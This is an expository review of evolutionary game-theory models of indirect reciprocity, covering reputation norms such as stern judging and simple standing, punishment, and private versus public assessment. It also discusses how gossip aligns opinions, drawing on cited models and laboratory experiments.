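Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, a good player who cooperates with a bad one keeps a good reputation. This causes a problem in a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. When a good player meets a bad one, the bad player cooperates to make amends, while the good player is supposed to defect. The good player would earn more by cooperating too. If doing so doesn't harm their reputation, unconditional cooperators do better than everyone else and spread.

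Stern judging avoids this problem but can fail in *snowdrift* games, where a player whose partner defects still does better by cooperating. Under stern judging, two bad players who meet are both supposed to defect, but in some snowdrift games either one would earn more by cooperating, even though observers would disapprove. L2 avoids this weakness because it has bad players always cooperate. Peña and colleagues proved that L2 is the only one of the leading eight that remains stable in every game they considered, provided that players always carry out their intentions and observers almost never make mistakes. In a plain donation game under the same conditions, all eight are stable.

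### Punishing instead of refusing

So far, the worst that can happen to a bad person is to go without help. Suppose a donor can also punish, giving up α to take β away from the recipient. If donors punish bad recipients, a good reputation is worth b + β rather than b, because it brings help and prevents punishment. This gives people a stronger reason to help.

However, punishment uses up resources on both sides. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) found that it rarely improves matters, because under most conditions either refusing to help was enough to maintain cooperation, or errors led to so much punishment that people would have been better off if nobody had helped or punished at all. They assumed that observers always see correctly what the donor did. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, dropped this assumption because people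 who refuse to help have good reason to disguise it.

Suppose punishment costs the donor 1 and the recipient 5. Observers notice only 15% of refusals, mistake the rest for help, and assign the wrong label one time in a hundred. Without punishment, helping a good recipient improves the donor's prospects by about 0.74, less than the 1 that helping costs, so cooperation collapses. With punishment, the improvement is about 1.47 and cooperation is stable. Since almost everyone is good, donors rarely have to punish anyone, and the average payoff is 3.90 out of a possible 4.

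If observers notice every refusal but assign the wrong label 42% of the time, refusal alone is again too weak to make the norm stable, and punishment again makes it stable. But 42% of recipients are then labelled bad, mostly by mistake, and donors punish them all. The average payoff is −0.2, which is lower than the 0 everyone would earn if nobody helped or punished.

Glynatsi and colleagues extended their exact conditions to norms with punishment and found six classes that are stable and fully cooperative as the error rate approaches zero. Across these classes, a good donor who meets a bad recipient can refuse or punish, and a bad donor who meets a good recipient can help, refuse or punish. If bad donors make amends by helping, punishing bad recipients sustains cooperation as long as b + β exceeds both c and α.

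In the strangest classes, a bad donor regains a good reputation by punishing a good recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as an apology, because the donor accepts a loss to recover its reputation, and a larger loss makes cooperation easier to maintain. But the recipient is harmed despite having done nothing wrong, so few people would recognise this as an apology.

### When a reputation is unknown

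Observers may also have no information about someone. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Heejeong Kim and Yohsuke Murase distinguish two ways this can happen, only one of which makes cooperation harder.

If nobody sees what a donor does, the donor may keep their old reputation. Suppose observers see one act in four. Each act is then a quarter as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but a reputation lasts four times as long, so a good one is worth 20 instead of 5. The two effects cancel out, so the conditions for stable cooperation stay the same. This assumes that people remain in the population long enough for their reputations to reflect how they act, and that assessment is public, since missed observations would otherwise lead to disagreements about reputations.

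In the other case, a recipient's reputation is sometimes unavailable, and both the donor and the observers treat the recipient as unknown. If reputations are available with probability q, cooperation requires qb > c, the same threshold as in Nowak and Sigmund's model. In our example, q must exceed one fifth. Full cooperation also requires donors to help unknown recipients, and observers to judge those donors as if the recipients were good. If donors punish recipients they know to be bad, the condition becomes q(b + β) > c, as long as punishing costs no more than helping. With β = 5, knowing one reputation in ten is enough. When other errors are rare, this extra stability barely reduces payoffs, because there is hardly anyone to punish.

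Shunning also becomes stable when some recipients are unknown, because a donor who loses a good reputation by refusing a bad person can regain it by helping an unknown one, so bad reputations no longer accumulate. Image scoring remains unstable even with unknown recipients.

Kim and Murase conclude that punishment is useful when reputations are missing or refusals are disguised, because both let defectors escape notice without giving cooperators a bad reputation. It does more harm than good when observers often assign the wrong label or intended help often fails, because many of those punished are then cooperators.

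### Groups of three or more

Unlike a donor who helps one person at a time, someone who contributes to a shared project can't choose who benefits. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* using a *public goods game*, in which each player can put one point into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor greater than 1 and divided equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With three players and a factor of 2, a contributor gets back only two thirds of a point from their own contribution, but if all three contribute, each gains a point.

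In these games, a player may face two good partners, two bad ones, or one of each. Wei and colleagues searched for norms that keep cooperation stable and found 656 combinations of assessment rule and action rule when the factor was 2. Only 128 remained when it was 1.1, which makes contributing much less productive. They summarise the common features of these combinations as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute if both partners are good, and a good player who does not contribute because one partner is bad should keep a good reputation.

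Good players stop contributing if even one of their two partners is bad. A lone defector in a cooperative population will nearly always be in a group with two good players, and if they tolerate one bad partner, the defector profits every time. Groups with two bad members hardly ever form while defectors are rare, so how observers judge behaviour in them makes little difference. However, the rule also harms the other good player, who loses the benefits of cooperation when a bad partner joins the group.

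Some norms can also leave a group stuck with mostly bad reputations. Under the leading eight, a population in which most people are bad gradually recovers, because bad donors meet good recipients and make amends. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, the population returns to high cooperation only if enough good people are left. Otherwise, almost everyone ends up bad and stays that way, because these norms give bad people few or no ways to make amends when good partners are scarce. Wei and colleagues found that this happens only if observers wrongly label people bad much more often than they wrongly label them good. The second kind of mistake helps a few defectors, but it also gives a population with hardly any good reputations left a way to recover.

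## What happens when observers disagree about who is good?

Public assessment is rarely realistic, because people in most groups witness different events, misread some of them and form their own opinions. Theorists record these private opinions in an *image matrix*, which has a row for each observer and a column for each person observed. Each entry shows whether that observer considers that person good or bad. If assessment is public, all entries in a column are the same.

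A single misunderstanding can split a group, even if all its members follow the same norm. Suppose A, B, C and D follow stern judging, so they condemn anyone who helps a bad person. They all start with good opinions of each other and watch every act.

1. A helps B, but D mistakes this for a refusal and labels A bad.
2. C helps A. A and B approve, but D thinks C has helped a bad person and labels C bad.
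3. D refuses to help A. D considers this justified, but the others think D has refused a good person and label D bad.
4. B helps C. A and C approve, but D labels B bad.

The image matrix now looks like this:

| | Opinion of A | Opinion of B | Opinion of C | Opinion of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | good | good | bad |
| **B** | good | – | good | bad |
| **C** | good | good | – | bad |
| **D** | bad | bad | bad | – |

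The split is permanent unless somebody makes another mistake. D condemns the others whenever they help each other, and they condemn D for refusing to help them.

Under simple standing, D would still misjudge A and refuse to help A, but the disagreement would not spread. Helping always earns a good label under that rule, so D would not condemn C for helping A. A could regain D's good opinion by helping anyone, and D could regain the others' good opinion in the same way.

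### How the leading eight cope with mistakes

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight in simulated populations whose members formed their own opinions. Each player had a 90% chance of seeing each act and a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or vice versa. The benefit and cost were the same as in our running example.

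In the first set of simulations, nobody changed strategy. Each population had 30 followers of one of the eight norms, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 defectors. In the second set, 50 players tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally switched at random to one of the same three strategies. The last column below shows how common each norm was in the long run.

| | Followers' opinions of each other that were good | Followers' opinions of defectors that were good | Long-run share following the norm |
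|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, standing** | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| **L2, consistent standing** | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| **L3, simple standing** | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| **L4** | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| **L5** | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
| **L6, stern judging** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **L7, staying** | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| **L8, judging** | 0% | 0% | 50% |

L3 to L6 almost disappeared, and defectors took over. Under these four norms, defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help each other. Stern judging did worst, because its followers' opinions were no more informative than a coin toss. The 50% for L8 is misleading, because its followers came to consider everyone bad and helped nobody.

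With L1 and L7, populations cycled from discriminating players to unconditional helpers to defectors, and defectors dominated at least about two thirds of the time. L2 was much better at keeping out unconditional helpers and defectors, but its followers often failed to help each other. Across the conditions that Hilbe and colleagues tried, the average cooperation rate with L2 rarely exceeded 65%.

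Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. With L1, L3, L4 and L7, populations that recover do so quickly, and in a large population the disagreement usually causes no refusals. With L6 and L8, it causes one refusal on average, and recovery takes much longer if it happens at all.

Under the four norms that recover quickly, observers approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient, so two observers who disagree about the recipient still agree about the donor. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, identified this judgement as the main factor in how fast each norm recovers. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, found that cooperative rules are stable under private assessment only if they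 include this judgement. Under public assessment, by contrast, condemning those who help bad people is one of stern judging's strengths.

But L3 and L4 approve of such help and still lost to defectors. Only L1 and L7 both approve of it and condemn a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, and even they could not keep out unconditional helpers.

### Why discriminating doesn't pay without agreement

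Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, explain why private opinions cause so much trouble for indirect reciprocity. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge Alice using his own opinion of Bob, so Alice would like to help if Charlie considers Bob good and perhaps refuse if Charlie considers him bad. But she knows only her own opinion of Bob, and if she can't infer Charlie's from it, she has no reason to let it affect her decision. She should then help everybody if helping leaves her better off on average, and nobody if it doesn't.

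To turn this into a proof, Murase and Hilbe start with the case in which only one randomly chosen person observes each act. Different people's opinions of Bob are then statistically independent. Let h be the share of all opinions that are good, and let R(X, A) be, as before, the probability that an observer approves of action A towards a recipient with reputation X. An observer considers the recipient good with probability h, so the chances of earning a good label are

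after helping: H₁ = h × R(good, help) + (1 − h) × R(bad, help),

after refusing: H₀ = h × R(good, refuse) + (1 − h) × R(bad, refuse).

Now take a single player who helps a fraction p of the time, in a population whose other members help only those they consider good. The player's average payoff is

b[H₀ + p(H₁ − H₀)] − cp = bH₀ + p[b(H₁ − H₀) − c].

This is linear in p, so the best choice is p = 1 if the expression in the last square brackets is positive and p = 0 if it is negative. Those who follow the norm help a fraction h of the time, which is between 0 and 1, so either unconditional helpers or defectors earn more than they do.

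To see which, we need to know h. Suppose observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time. Under stern judging, observers approve of a donor if the two agree about the recipient and disapprove if they disagree, errors aside. They agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², so h must satisfy

h = 0.98 × [h² + (1 − h)²] + 0.02 × 2h(1 − h).

The solution is h = 0.5. If Alice helps Bob, Charlie is equally likely to consider Bob good and probably approve, or to consider him bad and probably disapprove. Her chance of approval is the same if she refuses. Since helping does nothing for her reputation, she does best by never helping.

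Under simple standing, observers disapprove only if the donor refuses someone they consider good. This happens with probability h(1 − h), so

h = 0.98 × [1 − h(1 − h)] + 0.02 × h(1 − h),

which gives h = 0.875. Helping earns a good label 98% of the time. Refusing earns one 14% of the time, mostly because the observer also happens to consider the recipient bad. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good label by 0.84, which is worth 4.2 at a cost of 1. Alice does best by helping everybody, including people she considers bad.

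We can solve the same equations for image scoring and shunning. The last three columns below show what a player earns by following the norm, by always helping and by always refusing, when everyone else follows the norm.

| | Good opinions (h) | Gain in reputation from helping (H₁ − H₀) | Follow the norm | Always help | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 50% | 0.96 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
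| **Simple standing** | 87.5% | 0.84 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| **Stern judging** | 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Shunning** | 2% | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Murase and Hilbe prove that if observers form their opinions independently, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable, however complicated it is. Following the norm is never better than every alternative. Suppose a player ignores reputations and helps a random 87.5% of recipients in a population that follows simple standing. Observers can't see the opinions behind other people's decisions, so they can't tell this player from someone who follows the norm. The random helper therefore earns the same as everybody else and can spread by chance.

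The proof covers only populations with at most two strategies. Several models suggest that a mixture of simple standing and unconditional helping can keep out defectors, but Murase and Hilbe point out that nobody knows whether such mixtures could also survive a wider range of rival strategies. Other mechanisms, such as dividing the population into groups, might also sustain cooperation when observers form their opinions independently.

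### Generous scoring

If b(H₁ − H₀) equals c, the payoff line is flat and everybody earns the same, however often they help. This happens when observers approve of all help and forgive just the right share of refusals at random, a norm that Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, calls "generous scoring". Under this norm, observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so they don't need to agree about it.

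With a 2% error rate, observers in our example must forgive about 79% of refusals. About 97.5% of donors then help, and every possible strategy earns 3.9. But the share that observers must forgive depends on the exact benefit and cost. If observers assume a benefit of 5 and the true benefit is 4, helping is worth only 0.8 to the donor, and defectors do best.

### How much agreement is enough?

Opinions are rarely completely independent, since several people often see the same event. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement with a second quantity, h_G, which is the probability that Charlie considers Bob good if Alice does. h_G equals h if their opinions are independent, and 1 under public assessment. Murase and Hilbe show that h and h_G are all we need to know about the image matrix to work out whether a norm is stable against players who act differently but judge others the same way.

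Under stern judging, if Alice considers Bob good, helping him changes her chance of a good label by 0.96 × (2h_G − 1). In our example, this change is worth more than the cost of helping if h_G is above about 0.60. Without any agreement, h_G would be 0.50, so modest agreement is enough to make the norm stable, although only about 56% of opinions are favorable at that point.

Stern judging produces little agreement. Even if everyone watches every act, h_G remains at 0.5, because observers who disagree about the recipient always reach opposite verdicts on the donor.

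Simple standing has the opposite problem. If everyone watches every act, about 96% of opinions are good and h_G is about 0.98. But most of the bad opinions are mistakes that few other people share. If Alice considers Bob bad, there is still a 48% chance that Charlie considers him good. Alice gives up 1 to help Bob and gains about 2.3 in reputation, so she should ignore her own opinion and help. Discriminating would be worthwhile only if the 48% chance fell below 21%, which would require an h_G of about 0.995.

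A smaller benefit makes simple standing more stable because it reduces the reward for helping people whom others might consider good. Murase and Hilbe calculate that if everyone watches every act and errors are rare, simple standing is stable when the benefit is between one and two times the cost. Unconditional helpers can invade if the benefit is above that range, but there is no such upper limit under public assessment.

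Murase and Hilbe suggest that the need for agreement may limit the size of cooperative groups, since opinions align more easily in small groups. Their model doesn't test this directly. Gossip can also align opinions, but theorists have proposed several remedies for disagreement that don't rely on it.

### Graded scores

In the models above, one bad act is enough to change a person's label from good to bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two labels with private scores from −5 to +5. An observer adds a point after an act that is good under the norm and subtracts one after an act that is bad under it. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good, so a person with a score of +4 can still count as good after a few misunderstandings.

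Schmid and colleagues repeated the evolutionary simulations with the same benefit, cost and error rate as in 2018. L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population in the long run, and L8 almost 70%. Cooperation reached nearly 90% with L1, L2 and L7, and stayed above 80% when observers misread one act in ten. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors. Schmid and colleagues conclude that under private assessment, a norm must not be "gullible", meaning it must not approve of a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient.

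The most successful scales had an intermediate number of scores. With many possible scores, observers take longer to notice that someone has stopped helping, and defectors profit in the meantime. But for L2, even moving from two possible scores to three reduced its share of the population from 89% to 46%.

These results can be reconciled with the proof that no norm is stable without agreement, which Murase and Hilbe extended to any number of reputation levels. In the simulations, 90% of players saw each act, so their opinions were not independent. Graded scores helped them reach the same conclusion from mostly the same evidence, but would not help people who never witness the same events to agree.

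Graded scores also did little to keep out unconditional helpers. Schmid and colleagues found that these helpers and the norm's followers did about equally well against each other, so either could replace the other by chance. The norms became common mainly because they could displace defectors after a collapse. Their success might also depend on which rival strategies were included, since players could switch only among the norm, unconditional helping and defection.

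### Several observations and some forgiveness

Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* that observers consider several of a person's acts before judging and tolerate some bad ones, much as in tolerant scoring.

Forgiving people at random is much less effective. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, gave followers of the leading eight a small chance of approving of an act they would normally condemn. This lowered cooperation because observers forgave different people and so disagreed more often. Occasionally helping people with bad reputations was less harmful because everyone could see it, but it raised cooperation only slightly, and only under L7.

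Looking at two acts makes forgiveness less arbitrary. Suppose observers follow simple standing, look at two randomly chosen acts by each donor, and label the donor bad only if both acts count as bad. With a 2% error rate, more than 99.9% of opinions are favorable, even if observers form them independently. Followers of this rule earn almost 4, while a lone defector earns 0.2. Unconditional helpers earn very slightly less than followers, so they no longer have an advantage.

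But players can exploit this tolerance by refusing now and then. Someone who refuses one in eleven recipients at random saves about 0.09 by helping less often. Observers who sample two actions rarely see two refusals, so the player loses only about 0.06 from a worse reputation. This player earns 4.03, slightly more than the followers, so the norm is still not evolutionarily stable. Looking twice removes most of the damage done by errors and stops committed defectors, but it doesn't stop occasional cheating.

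### Judging from the donor's point of view

Another remedy is for Charlie to judge Alice's action by *her* opinion of Bob. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) studied this in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. Under stern judging, if Alice refuses to help Bob because she considers him bad, Charlie approves even if Charlie considers Bob good.

This removes the problem central to Murase and Hilbe's proof, because Alice's own opinion now affects how Charlie judges her. With stern judging, independent opinions and a 2% error rate, 98% of opinions are good if observers always take the donor's point of view. Helping someone she considers good raises Alice's chance of a good label by 96 percentage points, and helping someone she considers bad lowers it by the same amount, so discriminating is her best choice.

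In our example, stern judging becomes stable if observers take the donor's point of view a little more than one time in ten, although only about 56% of opinions are then good. If they do so half the time, 87.5% are good.

However, Charlie has to know what Alice thinks of Bob, and Alice has a reason to mislead him. If observers always accept the donor's opinion, someone who claims to think everyone is bad can refuse to help anyone and keep a good reputation. In our example, this player would earn 4.9 while the honest followers earn 3.9. The remedy works only if observers can tell a sincere opinion from an excuse, or if people cannot choose their opinions to suit themselves.

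### A shared assessor

The most direct solution is to let one person or institution judge everybody and announce the verdicts. If everyone accepts them, this restores public assessment, under which stern judging and simple standing are both stable.

The assessor does not have to be very accurate. Even if it assigns the wrong label one time in five, 80% of people have good reputations at any time, and both norms are still stable in our example. When private observers follow stern judging, only half of their opinions of others are good, even if they are wrong just one time in fifty. The assessor's mistakes do less harm because donors and observers share them, so a donor who refuses someone wrongly labelled bad does not get a bad reputation for it.

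An institution with several members can reduce these mistakes further. If three members judge each act independently and each is wrong one time in five, the majority is wrong about one time in ten. This fits the finding by Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin that the size and strictness of a public institution affect how much cooperation it produces.

But the assessor must see enough of what people do, and people must accept its verdicts over their own impressions. If only half of them do, donor and observer will both rely on the assessor in a quarter of encounters. In the rest, at least one uses a private opinion, and the two may disagree about whether the recipient deserved help.

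## What does gossip add, and why believe it?

Gossip can support indirect reciprocity by informing people about acts they did not see and by leading them to agree about each other's reputations.

The first effect helps when people know too few records. In our running example, donors must know more than 20% of all records to keep defectors from profiting. Suppose each person knows a random 10% from their own observations. If they also hear from two friends, who each know a separate random 10%, they will know about 27%, which is enough.

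The second effect helps when people have seen plenty but disagree, since no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are independent. In the earlier example of a group of four that follows stern judging, D mistakes A's help for a refusal and ends up at odds with everyone else. There would have been no quarrel if D had asked B about A and adopted B's opinion, or if B and C had adopted D's. In the second case, all three would have been wrong about A, but they would have approved of each other for refusing A, and A could have made amends by helping one of them. So gossip can stabilise cooperation even when it is false, as long as everyone believes it.

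### How much gossip is enough?

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much gossip a group needs to bring its opinions sufficiently into line. Their model repeats three steps:

1. Each observer judges each donor by one randomly chosen act, so opinions start out independent.
2. The group gossips. In each round, and separately for each person under discussion, everybody picks another member at random and adopts that member's opinion.
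3. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else, and donors use their new opinions to decide whom to help.

Once reputations have settled, players start to copy the strategies of those with higher payoffs. Kawakatsu and colleagues measure the amount of gossip by its duration τ, the number of gossip rounds divided by the number of people. In a group of 100, 50 rounds give a τ of 0.5.

Nobody learns about a new act in step 2, and copying leaves the average share of good opinions unchanged. But it makes people agree more. In a group of 100, two people have a one in a hundred chance of picking the same source in any round, and if they do, they must agree afterwards. Each round therefore removes about 1% of the remaining disagreement. As before, let h be the share of opinions that are good, and h_G the probability that Charlie considers Bob good if Alice does. Murase and Hilbe write the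 effect of gossip as

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

Without gossip, h_G equals h. As τ grows, h_G approaches 1, which is public assessment.

We can now find the critical duration for stern judging when observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time. Discriminating pays if h_G is above about 0.604, and at that point 55.7% of opinions are good. Putting these numbers into the equation gives 0.396 = 0.443e^(−τ), so τ must be at least about 0.11. A group of 100 needs 12 rounds of gossip. In general, if r is the ratio b/c and μ is the probability of assigning the wrong label, the critical duration is

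τ* = ln{[2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × r/(r − 1/(1 − 2μ))}.

The ratio r must also exceed 1/(1 − 2μ), as under public assessment. If the benefit were 2 instead of 5, the group would need 32 rounds.

The table below shows what a player earns in our example when everyone else follows stern judging.

| Rounds of gossip in a group of 100 | Good opinions | Follow the norm | Always help | Always refuse |
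|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| **12** | 56% | 2.24 | 1.79 | 2.21 |
| **40** | 72% | 2.88 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| **100** | 94% | 3.76 | 3.61 | 0.39 |
| **Unlimited** | 98% | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.20 |

Twelve rounds of gossip are barely enough to keep defectors out, and donors still refuse to help 44% of the time. Reaching a high level of cooperation takes much more gossip than keeping cooperation stable. Cooperation may also fail to start, even if it would be stable once established. When Kawakatsu and colleagues simulated a group of 100 with 40 rounds of gossip, universal defection was also stable, and the outcome depended on the initial mix of strategies.

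Larger groups need more rounds, because two people are less likely to pick the same source. A group of 1,000 needs about 113 rounds. A second version of the model avoids this by having one randomly chosen member, who doesn't have to know more than anyone else, act as the source for everybody. Each person consults the source with probability Q, so a donor and an observer both do so with probability Q². Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent if τ = −ln(1 − Q²). In our example, only a third of people need to consult the source, however large the group.

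Simple standing needs far more gossip than stern judging, because it rewards donors for helping people whom others might consider good. In our example, Murase and Hilbe's conditions imply that a group of 100 needs about 155 rounds of gossip to make discriminating worthwhile. But a lack of gossip does less harm to a group that follows simple standing, since its immediate problem is unconditional helpers rather than defectors.

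Everyone in the model can gossip with everyone else. If people gossip only within their own circles, each circle might reach a different consensus. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open how this would affect cooperation.

### When reports are wrong

Reports can change as people pass them on. Kawakatsu and colleagues model this by giving each listener a small chance of adopting the opposite of the source's opinion. With a 1% chance, about one in nine opinions will have flipped at least once after 12 retellings. Errors that are equally likely in both directions increase the amount of gossip needed. They also raise the minimum ratio of benefit to cost, even if gossip continues forever.

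If listeners' errors mostly turn bad reports into good ones, the group needs less gossip than it would with unbiased errors, and sometimes less than with no errors at all. Under stern judging, a strong bias toward turning good reports into bad ones can also help, although a mild one does harm when errors are common. A strong bias in either direction brings people to the same opinion quickly, and stern judging accepts refusing to help someone whom everyone considers bad. But a negative bias leaves fewer people with good reputations, so people help each other less. Under simple standing and shunning, the more negative the bias, the more gossip it takes to keep defectors out.

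Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, judged positive errors less favourably. They simulated about 200 agents who played public goods games in overlapping groups. Each group's permanent members chose the others using their own experience and gossip. With enough gossip, cooperators took over. They did well even when listeners often mistook good reports for bad ones, since a group that wrongly rejects one cooperator can choose another. Positive errors, in which listeners mistook bad reports for good ones, were more harmful because they let defectors into many groups. Errors in both directions did the most damage.

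The two models give different results because gossip serves a different purpose in each. Giardini and Vilone's agents need accurate information to avoid defectors, and gossip that wrongly clears a defector prevents this. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, observers already have their own information but lack agreement. Which errors matter more in a real group will depend on whether its members mainly need to identify defectors or to agree about people they already know. Giardini and Vilone also study partner choice, in which rejecting a good person does little harm if there are plenty of others.

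### Do people act on gossip?

In 2007 Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues compared gossip with direct observation in a giving game where students wrote short comments about other players' decisions. Donors helped generous players less often and stingy players more often when they read a comment instead of the player's record. *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) suggests that donors who read comments were being cautious, because some of the writers had seen only two of the six decisions.

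Other donors in the 2007 experiment saw a complete record of the recipient's acts together with a comment. Live Science, in *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth*, reported that donors helped 62% of the time when they saw only the record, 75% when a positive comment was added, and 50% when a negative one was added. The comments changed how often donors helped even though, according to Bownds (2007) in *Facts are no match for gossip*, the donors knew that the writer had no extra information.

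Sommerfeld told Live Science that rational players would have relied on the record alone. But outside the laboratory, a donor has good reason to care what others think of the recipient, because they will judge the donor's decision by that opinion. Even a comment that adds no facts shows how someone else interpreted the existing ones. Sommerfeld and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not want to depart from their group's opinion.

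In the 2008 experiment, 132 students in Kiel and Vienna played in groups of 12. A donor could pay €1.25 so that another player received €2. After six rounds, each student saw other players' complete records and wrote comments of up to 50 characters about those players. Each donor then met the same recipient three times, once with the recipient's record, once with a single comment, and once with three comments by different people. The donors didn't know it was the same person each time.

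Donors distinguished most sharply between generous and ungenerous recipients when they had three comments. For each additional time the recipient had given, the share of donors who helped rose by about 14 percentage points with three comments, 10 with one comment and 9 with the record. The recipient's past giving accounted for 98% of the variation in help with three comments, 61% with one comment and 46% with the record. However, these figures for variation describe six group averages rather than individual decisions, so they overstate how predictable donors were.

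The students also saw comments that the experimenters had selected in advance. After reading two negative comments and one positive, 32% of donors helped, compared with 71% after two positive and one negative. A single dissenting comment did not outweigh the majority, which suggests that one liar has limited influence when others tell the truth. Unexpectedly, donors who read three negative comments still helped about half the time, but there were few such donors and their responses varied widely.

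In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) tested both in a four-round public goods game. Some participants could send notes about members of their group to those members' future partners, at almost no cost, and some could pay to reduce another member's earnings by three times as much as they paid. The option to gossip increased both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish increased cooperation only in the last two rounds and lowered earnings overall.

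Gossip may be more effective when people can also exclude each other. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2014) reported on an experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz in which this combination raised cooperation. When excluded people returned, they conformed to the group's more cooperative behaviour. Exclusion is closer to partner choice than to indirect reciprocity. The same is true of part of what Wu and colleagues measured, because someone who fears a bad note may just want a profitable future partnership.

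Another problem with attributing these results to gossip is that a gossiper must first have seen something, and people may behave better just because somebody is watching. To isolate the effect of gossip, experimenters need a comparison group in which somebody watches but cannot pass on what they saw.

### Why would a gossiper tell the truth?

Lying about reputations can be profitable. In our example, a defector whose friends convince everyone that he is generous earns 5, while generous people earn 4. If such lies always worked, defectors with loyal friends would spread.

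The incentive to lie depends on whose success matters to the speaker. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* analyses this in terms of *fitness interdependence*, the extent to which one individual's success affects another's. Suppose B asks A whether C is reliable. If A and B share a boat, A has a reason to tell the truth, because A also loses when C cheats B. If C is A's brother, A may hide C's faults. If A and C are competing for B's help, A may lie to make C look bad.

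Indirect reciprocity can survive a good deal of lying. Fonseca and Peters (2018) likewise concluded from their work on trust that gossip does not need to be perfectly accurate. Suppose donors rely entirely on gossip, always recognise honest helpers, and sometimes hear false praise for a defector. In our example, a rare defector does worse than everyone else as long as fewer than four in five donors believe the praise. This is the familiar requirement that donors know more than a fifth of records. It assumes that the lies do no other damage, but a lie that only some people believe also creates disagreement.

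Listeners can protect themselves by asking several people. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* cites evidence from Hess and Hagen that people find gossip more credible when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider the speaker's relationship to the person discussed. *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip* extends the first finding to children. As with an institution of several members, the majority makes fewer mistakes than one person only if each has judged independently. If two of three people repeat what the third told them, asking all three is no better than asking one. Such repetition can mislead listeners, because Hess and Hagen also found that repetition alone makes gossip more believable. The copying that produces agreement in the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues also makes independent sources harder to find.

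Listeners can also check gossip against what they have seen themselves. The 2007 experiment suggests that this is a weak safeguard, since a comment changed people's decisions even when they had the complete record in front of them. Listeners also can't make this check if they have never met the person being discussed, which is when gossip is most useful.

A gossiper's own reputation may do more to keep gossip honest. In *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) say that people discount a report if they think the speaker has an interest in manipulating them. According to earlier research cited in *Trust tangles*, children trust people less when they detect deceptive motives, and when gossip contradicts their own experience, they consider the reputation of the person spreading it. A liar therefore risks losing influence, and a victim who finds out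 who spread the story may retaliate. But people who tell unwelcome truths also risk retaliation, so the threat discourages honest criticism as well as slander.

There is less evidence about what happens when people can gain by lying. The students in the 2008 experiment had no reason to lie, and Sommerfeld and colleagues call the setting a "benign world". The main finding of a later experiment is the title of its paper, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. Kawakatsu and colleagues point to earlier models in which dishonest gossipers sometimes do better than honest ones, usually reducing cooperation. In 2021, Giardini and colleagues still counted the honesty of gossip among the field's unsolved puzzles.

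Honest gossip can also mislead through what it leaves out. Giardini and colleagues report that people in laboratory studies tend to gossip about defectors, and that field studies of cattle ranchers and college rowers found much talk about those who let the group down. If ten people in a group of 100 cheat and most of the gossip is about them, a newcomer could hear nothing false and still think that cheating is common. A donor who has to guess about someone with no record may then wrongly expect that person to cheat.

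### Why bother to gossip?

People in one study of recorded conversations spent an average of 52 minutes a day talking about someone who wasn't there (Gilson, 2024, *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?*). This is puzzling in evolutionary terms because the speaker spends time and risks making an enemy, while the listener gets the information. Everyone benefits from a group in which people share such information, but each person seems to do best by listening and keeping quiet.

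Pan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* that gossiping spreads because gossipers receive more help than people who keep quiet. If B is known to gossip, A has a reason to treat B well, because B will tell others how A behaved. The more gossipers there are, the more people have to worry about their reputations.

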